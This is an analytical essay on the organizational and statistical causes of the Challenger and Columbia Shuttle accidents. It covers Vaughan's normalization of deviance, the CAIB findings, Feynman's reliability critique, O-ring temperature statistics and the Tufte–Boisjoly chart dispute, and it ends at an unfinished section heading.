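Before Columbia's last flight, much of the schedule pressure centered on NASA's plan to launch Node 2, a connecting module for the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The launch would complete the core of the American part of the station. The station project had run far over budget, and the White House and Congress were treating the date as a test of whether NASA could keep its promises.

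The CAIB found that meeting the date would take ten flights in about 16 months. Four of them would fall in the last five months, a workload the board compared with the effort just before the Challenger accident. NASA employees volunteered comments to the board about the pressure. Headquarters had distributed a screen saver that counted down to the launch.

The station also made it harder to delay STS-113, the mission for which Jerry Smelser presented his foam rationale in October 2002. STS-113 was to bring home three people from the station before they exceeded a limit of 180 days in orbit. They had launched on 5 June, so they would reach the limit on 2 December. The tank project's explanation of the foam loss was due on 5 December, so NASA could not have waited for it before launching and still brought them back in time.

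The CAIB thought that managers must have had both the crew's return and the Node 2 date in the back of their minds when they reviewed the foam. This inference is plausible, but the managers did not admit it. The limit on the crew's time in orbit was also less strict than it sounds, because other delays kept them there for about 185 days.

The Node 2 schedule may also help explain why Linda Ham reread Smelser's slides while Columbia was in orbit. If his rationale was unsound, NASA might have had to delay the next mission, STS-114, which she was due to help manage, and that could have delayed Node 2 as well. Her e-mail calling the rationale "lousy" shows that she recognized a bad argument, but not that she believed Columbia's crew was in danger and kept quiet to protect the schedule.

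No evidence from either accident shows that a manager approved a flight believing it would probably kill the crew. The Rogers Commission itself thought neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers considered the O-ring risk critical when they reviewed Challenger's last mission.

NASA was trying to fly more often throughout the years in which it accepted O-ring erosion, so the timing of those decisions does not show how much the schedule mattered. The timing of the foam decisions is more informative. NASA closed its first bipod anomaly in 1983 by repairing the Orbiter, and called foam damage an accepted flight risk in 1992, long before anyone set a date for Node 2. The Node 2 deadline may have made managers less willing to stop flying in 2002, but it cannot explain the earlier approvals.

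## Vaughan's view: each approval made the next one normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan offered an explanation for the many approvals that deadlines do not account for. She argued that the people who kept clearing the boosters to fly had come to regard the damage as normal, one decision at a time, and that each safe landing made the next approval easier. In her view, they were following their own rules and did not think they were gambling with the crew's lives.

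### The hypothesis she gave up

Vaughan at first suspected misconduct at NASA. In 1986 she was comparing corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence to build a general theory of misconduct in organizations, and she wanted a case from an organization not run for profit. NASA seemed to fit, because the Rogers Commission's main volume described schedule pressure, broken rules and suppressed warnings there, and she planned to give it a single chapter.

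In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes how this plan failed. She chose the three most controversial alleged rule violations and compared them with NASA's procedures. In the 13th month of the project, she concluded that all three actions had followed the rules. She dropped the hypothesis of misconduct and began asking what the decisions had meant to the people who made them.

The launch constraint on the nozzle joint was one source of confusion. Members of the commission were angry that Lawrence Mulloy had waived it before flight after flight, because they took "waive" to mean "ignore." Vaughan found that at NASA a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception to a rule after an extra review. She concluded that a constraint existed to ensure this review took place, not to stop flights. Mulloy had described the practice in much the same way. Marshall's written rule was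 stricter, however, and the waivers satisfied it only if the stronger leak check was a good enough reason to expect that the damage would not recur.

Vaughan then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 onward, in the order people made them. The National Archives held more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents that the commission had collected, along with transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 percent of the people interviewed had never testified in public. Vaughan also interviewed participants herself. She waited until 1992 to see the five most important NASA managers, so she would know enough to ask them new questions, and her first interviews with them lasted four to eight hours each.

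This slow method turned up things that the commission had missed. Its members had only a few months, so they searched the documents by names and key words, and they read only the boosters' review charts. Richard Feynman was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on these charts and compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words on the charts for other parts of the Shuttle. "The Acceptable Risk Process," a NASA document from 1981, explained that some risk would remain after engineers had done everything they could, and that before each launch they had to decide whether to accept it. The phrase was on the charts to show that they had completed this required step.

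Vaughan made a similar point about the word "catastrophe" in Roger Boisjoly's memo of July 1985. The word was an official category for the effect of a failure, and more than 700 Shuttle parts had the same classification as the booster joint. When engineers wanted to alarm one another, they used euphemisms such as "a long day." Her point is a useful warning to outsiders reading technical language, but it probably understates the memo, in which Boisjoly wrote plainly that people could die.

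The commission's choice of witnesses also affected its account. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference before Challenger's launch, but the commission called only the seven who had opposed launching, so the public saw a conflict between cautious engineers and reckless managers. Vaughan found that engineers and managers had agreed in the earlier records. The engineers who opposed launching Challenger had produced the charts and risk assessments that supported the previous flights.

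### The repeated sequence

In Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance," deviance is a departure from the design or the rules, as an outsider would see it, and normalization happens as insiders stop seeing it that way. In *Risk in the rules*, a Times Higher Education interview about the book, she said that behavior that looks deviant from outside can become normal and acceptable within an organization.

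In the history of the O-rings, Vaughan found a sequence of five steps that people kept repeating:

1. Inspectors found damage that signaled a possible danger.
2. Someone with authority officially acknowledged the danger.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
4. Officials formally accepted the risk.
5. The Shuttle flew.

Two approvals from 1985 show the steps in practice.

| Step | The cold launch of 51-C | The burned nozzle joint on 51-B |
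|---|---|---|
| Signal | Hot gas passed the primary rings in two field joints and left heavy soot. | A primary ring lost more than half its thickness, and the secondary ring also burned. |
| Acknowledgment | Mulloy ordered a full history of O-ring damage. | Marshall placed a launch constraint on the nozzle joint. |
| Review | Thiokol connected the damage with the cold, but thought such cold unlikely to return. | Mulloy and his colleagues blamed a leak check done at too low a pressure. |
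| Acceptance | Level I heard that the blow-by was an "acceptable risk." | Level I heard that the problem was "closed," and Mulloy waived the constraint. |
| Launch | 51-D flew safely in April. | 51-F and the next five missions flew safely. |

People took the warning seriously in both cases, at least at first. But they became willing to accept the damage once the review gave them an explanation for it. A safe landing then seemed to confirm that they had been right.

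The standard changed each time they did this. The designers had expected no erosion, so by the original standard every burned ring was a failure. Once officials had accepted some erosion, engineers compared new damage with the damage already accepted. In *Changing NASA* (2006), Vaughan adds that engineers usually calculated a safety margin in their first analysis, which implied that the design could tolerate even more damage.

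Flight 61-A returned in late 1985 with nozzle joint erosion of 0.075 inch. This would have been the deepest nozzle erosion in the program's history if 51-B had not already had erosion of 0.171 inch. Because of 51-B, the managers listed the damage from 61-A as within previously accepted experience.

Vaughan writes that NASA gradually accepted more and more erosion. Erosion did become more frequent, and the kinds of damage came to include blow-by and a burned secondary ring, but the deepest erosion in a field joint remained the 0.053 inch lost on STS-2 in 1981.

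Part of this process is ordinary engineering. A new machine rarely behaves exactly as its designers predicted, and engineers have to revise their expectations as they learn. The trouble starts when they revise the standard without noticing, because then hardly any result can count against the decision to fly. A reviewer in late 1985 who compared the latest O-ring with those from the last few flights would have seen nothing new, though a comparison with the original design would have shown that the joint had never worked as intended.

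### The production of culture

Vaughan gave three reasons why nobody broke the sequence of approvals. One was the "production of culture" among the engineers and managers who worked most closely on a problem. Their decisions built up a shared belief that the damage did not threaten the flight, and this belief influenced how they understood the next case.

In *System Effects* (2005), Vaughan explains the belief by the pattern in which evidence reached them:

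- **Mixed signals.** A flight with damage was followed by flights with less damage or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem or understood it. After STS-2, inspectors found no more erosion in a field joint for over two years.
- **Weak signals.** Some damage was outside the accepted range but seemed to come from circumstances that would not recur, such as the record cold before 51-C.
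- **Routine signals.** Damage became so frequent that people took it as a sign that the machine was working as predicted.

The setting made these signals harder to notice. Every Shuttle mission came back with anomalies on many parts, so another one was not alarming. The O-ring and foam incidents were also spread over years, and engineers dealt with them one at a time, so nobody at the time saw the pattern that appears when all the incidents are listed together.

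Vaughan also explains why such a belief lasts. People who have defended a decision in front of colleagues become committed to it, so they find it harder to change their minds when contrary evidence appears. Newcomers may find the practice strange, but they tend to go along with it once they learn the reasoning and hear that this is how things are done.

### The culture of production

The "culture of production" refers to pressures from outside the work group. The White House and Congress cut NASA's budgets at the start of the Shuttle program and made efficiency the measure of success. NASA's leaders responded by speeding up the launch schedule and watching costs. According to Vaughan, this changed an agency devoted to technical excellence into one that also had to meet business and bureaucratic demands.

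In Vaughan's account, people rarely noticed a choice between schedule and safety, so her view differs from the charge that managers chose the schedule. Engineers learn from their training and their first jobs to expect deadlines, limited money and compromise. NASA's managers had the same background. "We are all engineers by training, so by training we think alike," one of them told her.

In 1992, a booster manager at Marshall told Vaughan that he had spent far more time each day on the boosters' parachutes than on their joints. If the parachutes failed, the boosters sank and NASA lost expensive hardware, whereas on the joints "we were just eroding O-rings." He was looking back six years after Challenger, but his remark shows how cost could direct a manager's attention without any decision to neglect safety.

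NASA did stop for problems it recognized as dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. It postponed Challenger's last launch three times and the mission before it seven times. The same booster engineers who opposed launching Challenger had earlier initiated a two-month delay. Vaughan took this as evidence against the popular picture of NASA as reckless. NASA could delay flights for an obvious threat, but not for a long study of damage that the vehicle seemed to tolerate.

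Following procedure further reassured managers and engineers, who believed that completing every required step meant they had done everything possible to make the mission safe.

### Structural secrecy

The third cause, structural secrecy, is Vaughan's explanation for why senior officials and safety staff did not intervene. She defines it as the way that "organization structure and information dependence obscured problem seriousness" from the people responsible for oversight. This can happen without anyone hiding anything. In her view, everyone at NASA knew about the eroded rings and the falling foam, and the important question was how they judged the risk.

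Vaughan describes the Flight Readiness Review as adversarial and open to all, which makes its failure harder to explain. At the lowest level, people argued for whole days over thick packages of charts. By the top review, she found, the booster material had shrunk to two pages, presented in ten minutes, and the contradictory data had disappeared. The reviews after 51-C fit this description, because the charts for Level I left out the point about temperature.

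A longer presentation would have solved only part of the problem, because senior reviewers relied on the project and its contractor to run the tests, choose the comparisons and calculate the margins. Reviewers could question the reasoning and refuse to approve the flight, but one who doubted that erosion would stop at 0.090 inch had no second calculation to compare with Thiokol's. Under these conditions, tough questions are more likely to expose a badly prepared presentation than a wrong analysis. Once one level accepted an argument, the argument went to the next level with that approval attached. Vaughan therefore concluded that the reviews had "ratified" the problems they were supposed to catch.

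The safety organizations had the same weakness. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency's programs for money and authority and could not run their own tests to challenge an assessment. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected the program only occasionally. Neither was likely to hear about a problem unless the engineers had already classified it as serious.

The Rogers Commission had seen much of the same evidence and blamed managers for not passing on bad news. Vaughan thought different managers in the same jobs would have produced the same result. The charts from 51-C don't show which view is right, because any summary has to leave something out, but a person still chose what to omit.

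### The teleconference as another approval

Vaughan reconstructed the teleconference of 27 January 1986 from the transcripts of all 34 participants. She concluded that the same three causes had produced the decision made there, although she had expected it to be a separate mistake. The group treated one more anomaly, the extreme cold, as acceptable.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) later explained this in more detail. Nobody had ever reopened a readiness decision on the night before a launch, so there was no procedure for it. The participants fell back on the habits of the Flight Readiness Review, which followed a chain of command and required numbers that Boisjoly could not supply. Some engineers with relevant information stayed silent because the joint was not their specialty or because they assumed others had better data.

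Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, and most of them corrected only small points of fact. Only Boisjoly rejected her interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." In his *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Peter Meiksins (1997) found the book mostly persuasive but noted that Vaughan seemed to have had limited access to events inside Thiokol.

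### How the theory reached the Columbia investigation

Vaughan ended her book by warning that NASA's new leaders talked about safety but were also cutting budgets, and that few of the senior people who had lived through Challenger were still there. "History repeats," she wrote, "as economy and production are again priorities." She expected another accident because new people in the same positions would face the same pressures.

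After Columbia was lost, the CAIB's chairman, Harold Gehman, read the book within two weeks and began recommending it to his colleagues. Vaughan (2006) recounts in *NASA Revisited* that she testified in April 2003, advised the investigators studying NASA's decisions about foam, and joined the board's staff that summer.

Those investigators had also examined problems that NASA handled well in the same period. The CAIB cites faulty wiring and cracked balls in support rods, which led NASA to stop launching, sometimes for months. These cases are an important check on the theory because the same agency, under the same budget and schedule, grounded the Shuttle for some faults and flew with others. The CAIB's explanation was that the wiring and cracked balls could clearly lead to the loss of a mission, while foam and O-ring erosion looked like minor nuisances.

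Gehman at first doubted that NASA's past was among the causes of the accident, telling Vaughan, "History is a scene setter, not a cause." She offered to write a chapter as an experiment, and he accepted it when he saw the draft. It was published as chapter 8 of the report, "History As Cause," and its opening section contradicts him in nearly the same words: "History is not just a backdrop or a scene-setter."

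Thirteen readers then went through the draft line by line for four hours. They objected to its "bombastic and poetic" style and removed a sentence that placed responsibility above middle managers such as Linda Ham. Vaughan says none of her original points were lost. The board had documents and interviews she had not collected and could have rejected her comparison. But its members had read her book early in their investigation, so they examined much of this evidence with her ideas already in mind.

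### History as cause

The CAIB used "history" in two senses. One was the Shuttle's political history, in which the White House, Congress and NASA's leaders made promises and cut budgets in ways that changed the agency's structure and values. The other was the record of engineering decisions, in which the first acceptance of damage became a precedent for the rest. Introducing this part of the report, the board wrote that NASA's organizational culture had "as much to do with this accident as the foam."

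Chapter 8 also has the best-known description of the moving standard. Engineers and managers added worsening damage to their experience base, which "functioned as an elastic waistband." They treated flights that had survived damage as valid evidence for flying again, then turned that evidence into a supposed safety margin.

The label "in-family" made this normalization easier. NASA had introduced it after Challenger so that unfamiliar, "out-of-family" problems would get more attention, but familiar problems then got less, however dangerous they were. The CAIB called it "a strange term indeed for a violation of system requirements."

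The board was equally critical of how the Flight Readiness Review reached its decisions. Each level had to reach consensus, and everyone responsible signed. The CAIB concluded that this "in effect renders no one accountable." Doubts could be lost on the way up because each level passed on its agreement but not the argument behind it. The process was also designed to turn known problems into acceptable flight risks, and the board observed that it had done so.

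The board compared the STS-112 foam strike of October 2002 with the cold launch of January 1985. Both were unusually strong warnings and came close to an accident. In each case, engineers decided that the event was unlikely to recur and had done no serious harm, so they treated a strong warning as a weak one. NASA then did not gather the data it would soon need. Nobody tested what a piece of bipod foam would do to the front edge of a wing, and measuring the effect of cold on O-ring erosion remained a low priority.

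### How the two cases differed

The CAIB and Vaughan both stressed the similarities, but their accounts include several differences:

| | Challenger | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Start of normalization | After the second flight, when a burned ring came back | Before the first flight, when planners budgeted for replacing damaged tiles |
| Written concern beforehand | Memos from booster engineers as the damage grew worse | No comparable series of memos about foam |
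| Final discussion | One evening before launch, among 34 people | During the 16-day flight, among people at several NASA centers |
| How managers ran it | By the formal habits of a readiness review | Loosely, through informal contacts, while holding engineers to procedure |
| Safety staff | Nobody invited them | They attended and agreed |

Vaughan thought the early start might explain the missing memos. NASA expected tile damage in flight and had planned for repairs since the design stage. When foam damaged the tiles on the first mission, NASA put the damage in an existing maintenance category. Nobody had to argue that it was acceptable, so engineers had no occasion to object.

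This is plausible, though Vaughan goes too far when she writes that the foam history had "no worried engineers." The team that studied the debris damage on STS-27R urged NASA to eliminate other sources of debris, and the head of safety questioned the rationale for flying after STS-112. The CAIB's narrower claim, that it found no written record of *escalating* concern, fits the evidence better.

The missing memos also leave the theory with less to explain about the foam than about the O-rings, where it has to explain why people kept flying while some of their colleagues were becoming alarmed. There was much less alarm about the foam before Columbia's last launch. The serious disagreement came after the readiness review, while the Shuttle was in orbit.

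When Vaughan prepared her testimony in April 2003, she had seen no evidence that schedule pressure had directly affected the decisions about Columbia, an apparent difference from Challenger. A field investigator later reported such evidence, and the board included it. Her readiness to record a difference between the two accidents counts in favor of her method.

The board wrote that individuals always remain responsible for their actions, but that NASA could not solve its problems by replacing them. At a dinner at Headquarters after the report came out, two NASA administrators questioned this. They pointed out to Vaughan that a leading engineer in each case had taken his concerns up to a certain level and then stopped, and asked her why changing the engineers was not the answer.

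### Forty years later

Vaughan looked back on this work in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (winter 2025–26). She recalled that, from the Rogers Commission's report, "it looked like you had amoral, calculating managers." She changed her mind after reading an archived exchange between a commissioner and a NASA manager who had pushed for the launch. The commissioner had not understood the manager's language, and so had not understood how NASA made the decision.

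She still describes Challenger as a mistake the organization produced, and she now also points out that the engineers could not monitor the O-rings during a flight. They had to wait for the boosters to come back, work out what had gone wrong and try to prevent it from happening again. Before January 1986, every ring they examined had come from a flight that ended safely.

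## The view that the evidence was misread

Some critics think the main failure in both cases was faulty inference. In their view, people at NASA and its contractors took a series of safe returns as proof of safety, and before Challenger they missed a link between O-ring damage and cold that was already present in the flight records. Readers can check much of this argument with arithmetic.

### Feynman's appendix

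The argument goes back to Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At 1 in 100,000, he pointed out, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

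Feynman compared these figures with the history of solid-fuel rockets. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Because that count included the early failures of new designs, Feynman suggested 1 in 50 for a mature rocket. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. Each Shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk.

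NASA had rejected this kind of comparison in a study dated February 1985, arguing that Ullian's figures came from unmanned rockets and that for a vehicle with a crew the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman could not tell whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

The estimates for the Shuttle's main engines varied just as widely:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of engine failure per mission |
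|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Rocketdyne's engineers were far more optimistic than Marshall's, so the disagreement did not simply divide managers from engineers. Feynman made a rough estimate from test data. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine ran for about 500 seconds on a mission, so his guess implied a 1 in 500 chance of a surprise per engine per mission, not counting the known problems NASA had not yet solved.

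Feynman's main point about the O-rings was that erosion was "a clue that something was wrong." He thought officials misused an engineering term when they claimed a safety factor of three for the eroded rings. Engineers may design a bridge to carry three times its expected load, to allow for surprises. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has failed.

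He also examined the formula that engineers used to predict erosion. They had reasonable physics for the heat where a jet of gas hit the ring, but they assumed that the amount of rubber lost rose with the 0.58 power of the heat, an exponent they got by fitting data on a similar material. Some data points were twice as high as the fit predicted, so erosion twice as deep as expected would not have been surprising. With errors that large, the 5 percent margin in the 1984 flight rationale offered little protection. The engineers who used Crater to assess Columbia's wing in 2003 also lacked the data to know how far to trust their formula.

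Vaughan's correction about the phrase "acceptable risk" does not affect this part of his argument, because he objected to what officials inferred from the erosion, whatever they called it.

Feynman found a similar decline in standards for the main engines. Under the original rule, NASA could certify a part for a given running time only if two samples had each run for twice as long without failing. Then cracks appeared in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA set the limit for those blades at 1,375 seconds. People defended the new limit by citing a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking. Two other turbines that had run at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them.

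By contrast, Feynman saw no gradual weakening of standards for the flight software, even though its programmers worked for the same agency and under the same launch schedule. A separate group tested the software as a suspicious customer would, and any error they found at that stage caused considerable concern.

Feynman suggested that NASA's managers might have exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability to protect its funding, or might sincerely have believed their figures because they communicated so badly with their engineers. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA*, he said publicly that NASA had either intentionally misled Congress and the public or lacked common sense.

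### What a run of safe flights can show

NASA had flown 24 missions without losing a Shuttle before Challenger's last launch. If every flight has the same chance p of ending in disaster, and one flight's outcome does not affect another's, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)^24.

| Chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98 percent |
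| 1 in 1,000 | 98 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 79 percent |
| 1 in 50 | 62 percent |
| 1 in 25 | 38 percent |

A perfect record was therefore likely even if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right, and only about 1.3 times as likely if the managers' figure was right. Someone who initially found the two figures equally plausible should have raised their confidence in the managers' figure only from 50 percent to 56 percent.

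Statisticians can also reverse the calculation to find the highest risk at which 24 safe flights in a row would still have had a 5 percent chance, the usual cutoff. Setting (1 − p)^24 equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.117, so the record was compatible with a risk of almost 12 percent per flight, or about one loss in every nine launches. To rule out a risk of 1 in 100 by this standard, NASA would have needed 299 safe flights in a row. To establish a risk of 1 in 100,000, it would have needed about 300,000, or more than 12,000 years of flights at the planned rate of 24 a year.

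The same calculation applies to the foam. The three harmless bipod losses that Jerry Smelser cited in October 2002 are compatible with a chance as high as 63 percent that the next large piece would destroy the Orbiter. Adding the loss on STS-112 lowers that limit only to 53 percent. Smelser also cited 112 flights without serious foam damage, which was better evidence about the risk per launch but was still compatible with a risk as high as 2.6 percent. The real risks may have been much lower, but there were too few safe flights to rule out risks this high.

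All these figures depend on the assumption that the flights were independent trials with identical risks, which they were not. NASA changed the putty, the leak check and the tank's foam over the years. Some of these changes may have made the Shuttle safer and others more dangerous. The assumption is most misleading when a new flight differs from all the earlier ones. For example, a thousand safe launches in warm weather would reveal little about the risk of a launch at 31°F.

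Counting only disasters also leaves out most of the evidence. Feynman argued that unless the true risk was tiny, near failures should show up within a reasonable number of flights, and engineers could use them to estimate the risk. NASA had many such warnings before January 1986. Inspectors found erosion, blow-by or heat damage in a field or nozzle joint after 14 of the 23 flights whose boosters they could examine.

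### The flights left off the chart

On the night before Challenger's launch, people discussing temperature looked only at flights with damaged O-rings because they thought the undamaged flights contained no information about temperature. Damage had occurred on both cold and warm days, so temperature seemed to make no difference. Cherry's *Challenger*, a university handout from 1995, reproduces this comparison as a graph. The points form a rough U, with three incidents of damage on 51-C at 53°F, two on 61-A at 75°F, and one on each of the five flights in between.

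Simonoff (1999) lists the joint temperatures of all 23 flights, and sorting them by damage makes the mistake easy to see:

| Condition of the field-joint O-rings | Joint temperature at launch, °F |
|---|---|
| Damaged | 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70, 75 |
| Undamaged | 66, 67, 67, 67, 68, 69, 70, 70, 72, 73, 75, 76, 76, 78, 79, 81 |

The damaged flights alone are spread fairly evenly over the temperature range, but every flight colder than 66°F came back damaged. The question was how often damage occurred at each temperature, which nobody could answer without also counting the undamaged flights.

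The Rogers Commission made that count after the accident and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. It concluded that damage was almost certain below 65°F.

If temperature made no difference and the seven damaged flights fell at random among the 24, there would be only about a 0.3 percent chance that all four cold flights were damaged. There are 10,626 ways to choose four flights out of 24, and only 35 of them consist entirely of damaged flights.

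The commission's 20 warm flights included STS-4, although its boosters sank and nobody inspected them. Leaving that flight out, or assuming that its O-rings were damaged, makes little difference to the result. Two other ways of counting change it more.

| What is counted | Cold flights damaged | Warm flights damaged | Chance of damage on all four cold flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field joints, as the commission counted them | 4 of 4 | 3 of 20 | 0.3 percent |
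| The same, without STS-4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 | 0.4 percent |
| The same, assuming damage on STS-4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 20 | 0.7 percent |
| Only flights with a 200 psi leak check on all field joints | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 | 1.1 percent |
| Field and nozzle joints together | 4 of 4 | 10 of 19 | 11 percent |

The leak check offers a rival explanation, because all four cold flights had the 200 psi test that blew holes in the putty. But most of the warm flights with the same test had no field-joint damage, so the leak check cannot easily explain the whole pattern. (These figures come from the commission's flight-by-flight table. It shows field-joint damage on six of the 15 flights tested at 200 psi, fewer than the "over half" in the commission's text.)

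Including the nozzle joints makes the link between cold and damage much weaker, because they were often damaged in warm weather too. The field joint had a different design, which was a good reason to study it separately, but the readiness reviews had usually covered damage to both joints together. A reviewer who thought of all the damage as "O-ring erosion" would have had a harder time seeing the effect of cold.

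Thiokol's test firings also count against the idea that cold alone was enough to damage an O-ring. The company fired eight motors on the ground with joints at 61°F or below, including three between 40 and 49°F, and the commission's table lists no field-joint damage on any of them. However, workers had smoothed the putty in test motors by hand, and the table records no leak-check pressure for these firings, so hot gas may have had fewer holes to pass through. Cold may have mattered mostly when gas had already got through the putty.

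Even the figure of 0.3 percent makes the evidence look a little stronger than it was, because the commission chose where to divide cold from warm after seeing the results. But no flight launched at a temperature between 63 and 66°F, so that gap was a natural place to divide them. Thiokol's engineers also had a physical reason to expect the effect, since their laboratory tests had shown that cold rubber sprang back more slowly.

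### Estimating the risk at 31°F

The commission's count shows that cold made damage more likely, but launch officials also needed to know how likely the cold was to destroy the Shuttle. In 1989, the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that risk from the joint temperatures and O-ring damage on the 23 flights with recovered boosters. They used logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve that keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. They found strong evidence of a temperature effect and estimated at least a 13 percent chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have cut the estimate to about 2 percent.

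A National Research Council committee had already worked through a very similar calculation in 1988, in the National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*. It assumed that each of the six field joints had the same chance p of primary-ring erosion, and that this chance depended on the joint's temperature t in degrees Fahrenheit and the leak-check pressure s in psi:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = 7.8 − 0.17t + 0.0024s

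The minus sign before the temperature term means erosion became less likely as the joint got warmer. The committee's 90 percent interval for that coefficient ran from −0.28 to −0.06, so the data gave fairly good evidence of an effect. The pressure coefficient could easily have been zero. At 200 psi, the formula gives about a 1 percent chance of erosion per joint at 75°F, 33 percent at 53°F and 95 percent at 31°F.

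Erosion of one ring would not destroy a Shuttle, so the committee broke the path to disaster into steps:

| Step in one joint | Evidence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Hot gas erodes the primary ring | The fitted curve at 31°F | 0.95 |
| Gas also gets past that ring | 7 of 24 eroded primary rings | 0.292 |
| The gas damages the secondary ring | 2 of those 7 cases | 0.286 |
| The secondary ring then fails | No failures before Challenger | Unknown |

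The first three numbers multiply to 0.079. The committee did not assign a value to the last because it had no flight data for it. If a damaged secondary ring failed one time in four, the chance of losing at least one of the six joints would be about 11 percent. If it failed half the time, which is one way to read Roger Boisjoly's phrase "a jump ball," the chance would be about 22 percent.

These results are much less certain than their reported precision suggests. The committee called its example only an illustration of the method, and two of its steps relied on a handful of damaged rings from both field and nozzle joints. The 90 percent interval for the first step alone ran from about 0.5 to 1. The flights' temperatures spanned 28 degrees, and the prediction for Challenger was for a temperature 22 degrees below the coldest of them. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008) argued in *Bayesian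 Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data* that logistic regression is poorly suited to extrapolating this far. They proposed a model that combines the data with engineers' judgment about what happens outside the tested range.

Later analyses still estimate a high chance of damage. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) gives an 87 percent chance that at least one primary O-ring would be damaged at 31°F, with a range of 62 to 99 percent. That estimate starts by assuming that damage at this temperature was about 80 percent likely. Without that assumption, it rises to 99 percent. *A conservation law for posterior predictive variance* (2024) revisits an example by the statistician Draper, who also allowed for uncertainty about which model was right and got a range of 33 to 100 percent. These figures are for damage to a ring, which several Shuttles had survived, not for loss of the vehicle.

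Deciding whether to wait did not require a precise estimate of the risk. Even an 11 percent risk of disaster was thousands of times the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, and a delay of hours or days could have removed much of that risk.

### The dispute over the engineers' charts

Edward Tufte, a specialist in displaying statistical information, blamed the launch partly on the charts Thiokol's engineers presented that night. In his 1997 book *Visual Explanations*, he argued that the engineers had the right theory but failed to show the evidence for it. None of their 13 charts plotted O-ring damage against temperature. They gave temperatures for only two earlier flights, 51-C and 61-A, and left out the flights without damage. They also concentrated on blow-by, which invited the reply that it had happened at 75°F as well as at 53°F.

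Tufte drew the chart he thought the engineers should have made. He gave each flight a damage score that combined erosion, heating and blow-by, weighted by severity, and plotted it against temperature. Flight 51-C scored 11 and 61-A scored 4. If they had shown such a chart, he wrote, "no one would have dared" to launch in such cold weather. Perrow made a similar complaint.

Boisjoly answered Tufte in 2002, in a paper with the philosopher Wade Robison and two of Robison's former students, David Hoeker and Stefan Young. They wrote that the engineers could not have drawn the chart because they did not have the temperatures. In September 1985 Boisjoly had listed information that might explain the damage, including the air temperature at each launch, but he never received that information. Air temperatures alone would not have been enough. When 51-C lifted off, the air was at 64°F but the O-rings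 were still at about 53°F after days of cold, so engineers also needed to know how long each Shuttle had stood on the pad and in what weather.

They also argued that Tufte had plotted the wrong thing. The engineers feared that a cold O-ring would not seal in time, and the evidence for that was blow-by, not erosion. On 51-C, Boisjoly had seen jet-black soot along 80 degrees of one joint and 110 degrees of another. The soot on 61-A was light gray and covered only 30 to 40 degrees. A single damage score hid this difference in kind. In their account, the engineers were arguing that NASA should not launch far outside the conditions in which the Shuttle had already flown, and did not claim to have proved a trend.

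Finally, the reply accused Tufte of mixing air temperatures with O-ring temperatures. This charge looks mistaken, because the Rogers Commission's table labels the figures for every flight as joint temperatures. But the commission published that table after the accident, so the table does not show that the engineers had the figures in January 1986.

Accounts also differ on which flights people compared that night. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley wrote that the temperatures of all seven flights with O-ring damage played an important part in the discussion. Boisjoly and his co-authors wrote that the engineers knew the O-ring temperatures of only two earlier flights. If they were right, the argument was about 51-C and 61-A, and the engineers had even less data than the later graphs suggest.

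The reply is convincing about the evening, since engineers with a few hours to prepare could hardly have reconstructed the temperatures of two dozen launches. Tufte also claimed too much for his chart. It would have answered the objection about 61-A and given Boisjoly some of the numbers he lacked when asked to quantify his concern. But all four cold flights on it had landed safely, and the deepest field-joint erosion had occurred at 70°F, on STS-2. Managers who had already accepted that erosion might have seen in the chart only more damage of a kind they thought the joint could survive.

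His criticism applies better to the year before the launch. Thiokol had suspected since early 1985 that temperature contributed to the damage, but neither the company nor NASA compared damage with temperature across all the flights. The Rogers Commission published that comparison about four months after the accident.

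## Where the explanations disagree and what the record shows

People who blame NASA's managers, people who follow Vaughan, and people who blame faulty inference mostly agree on what happened. They disagree about what the managers believed, what the reviews could do, how much the engineers knew, and whether anyone could have recognized the pattern before the accidents.

### Did managers hide the damage or stop noticing it?

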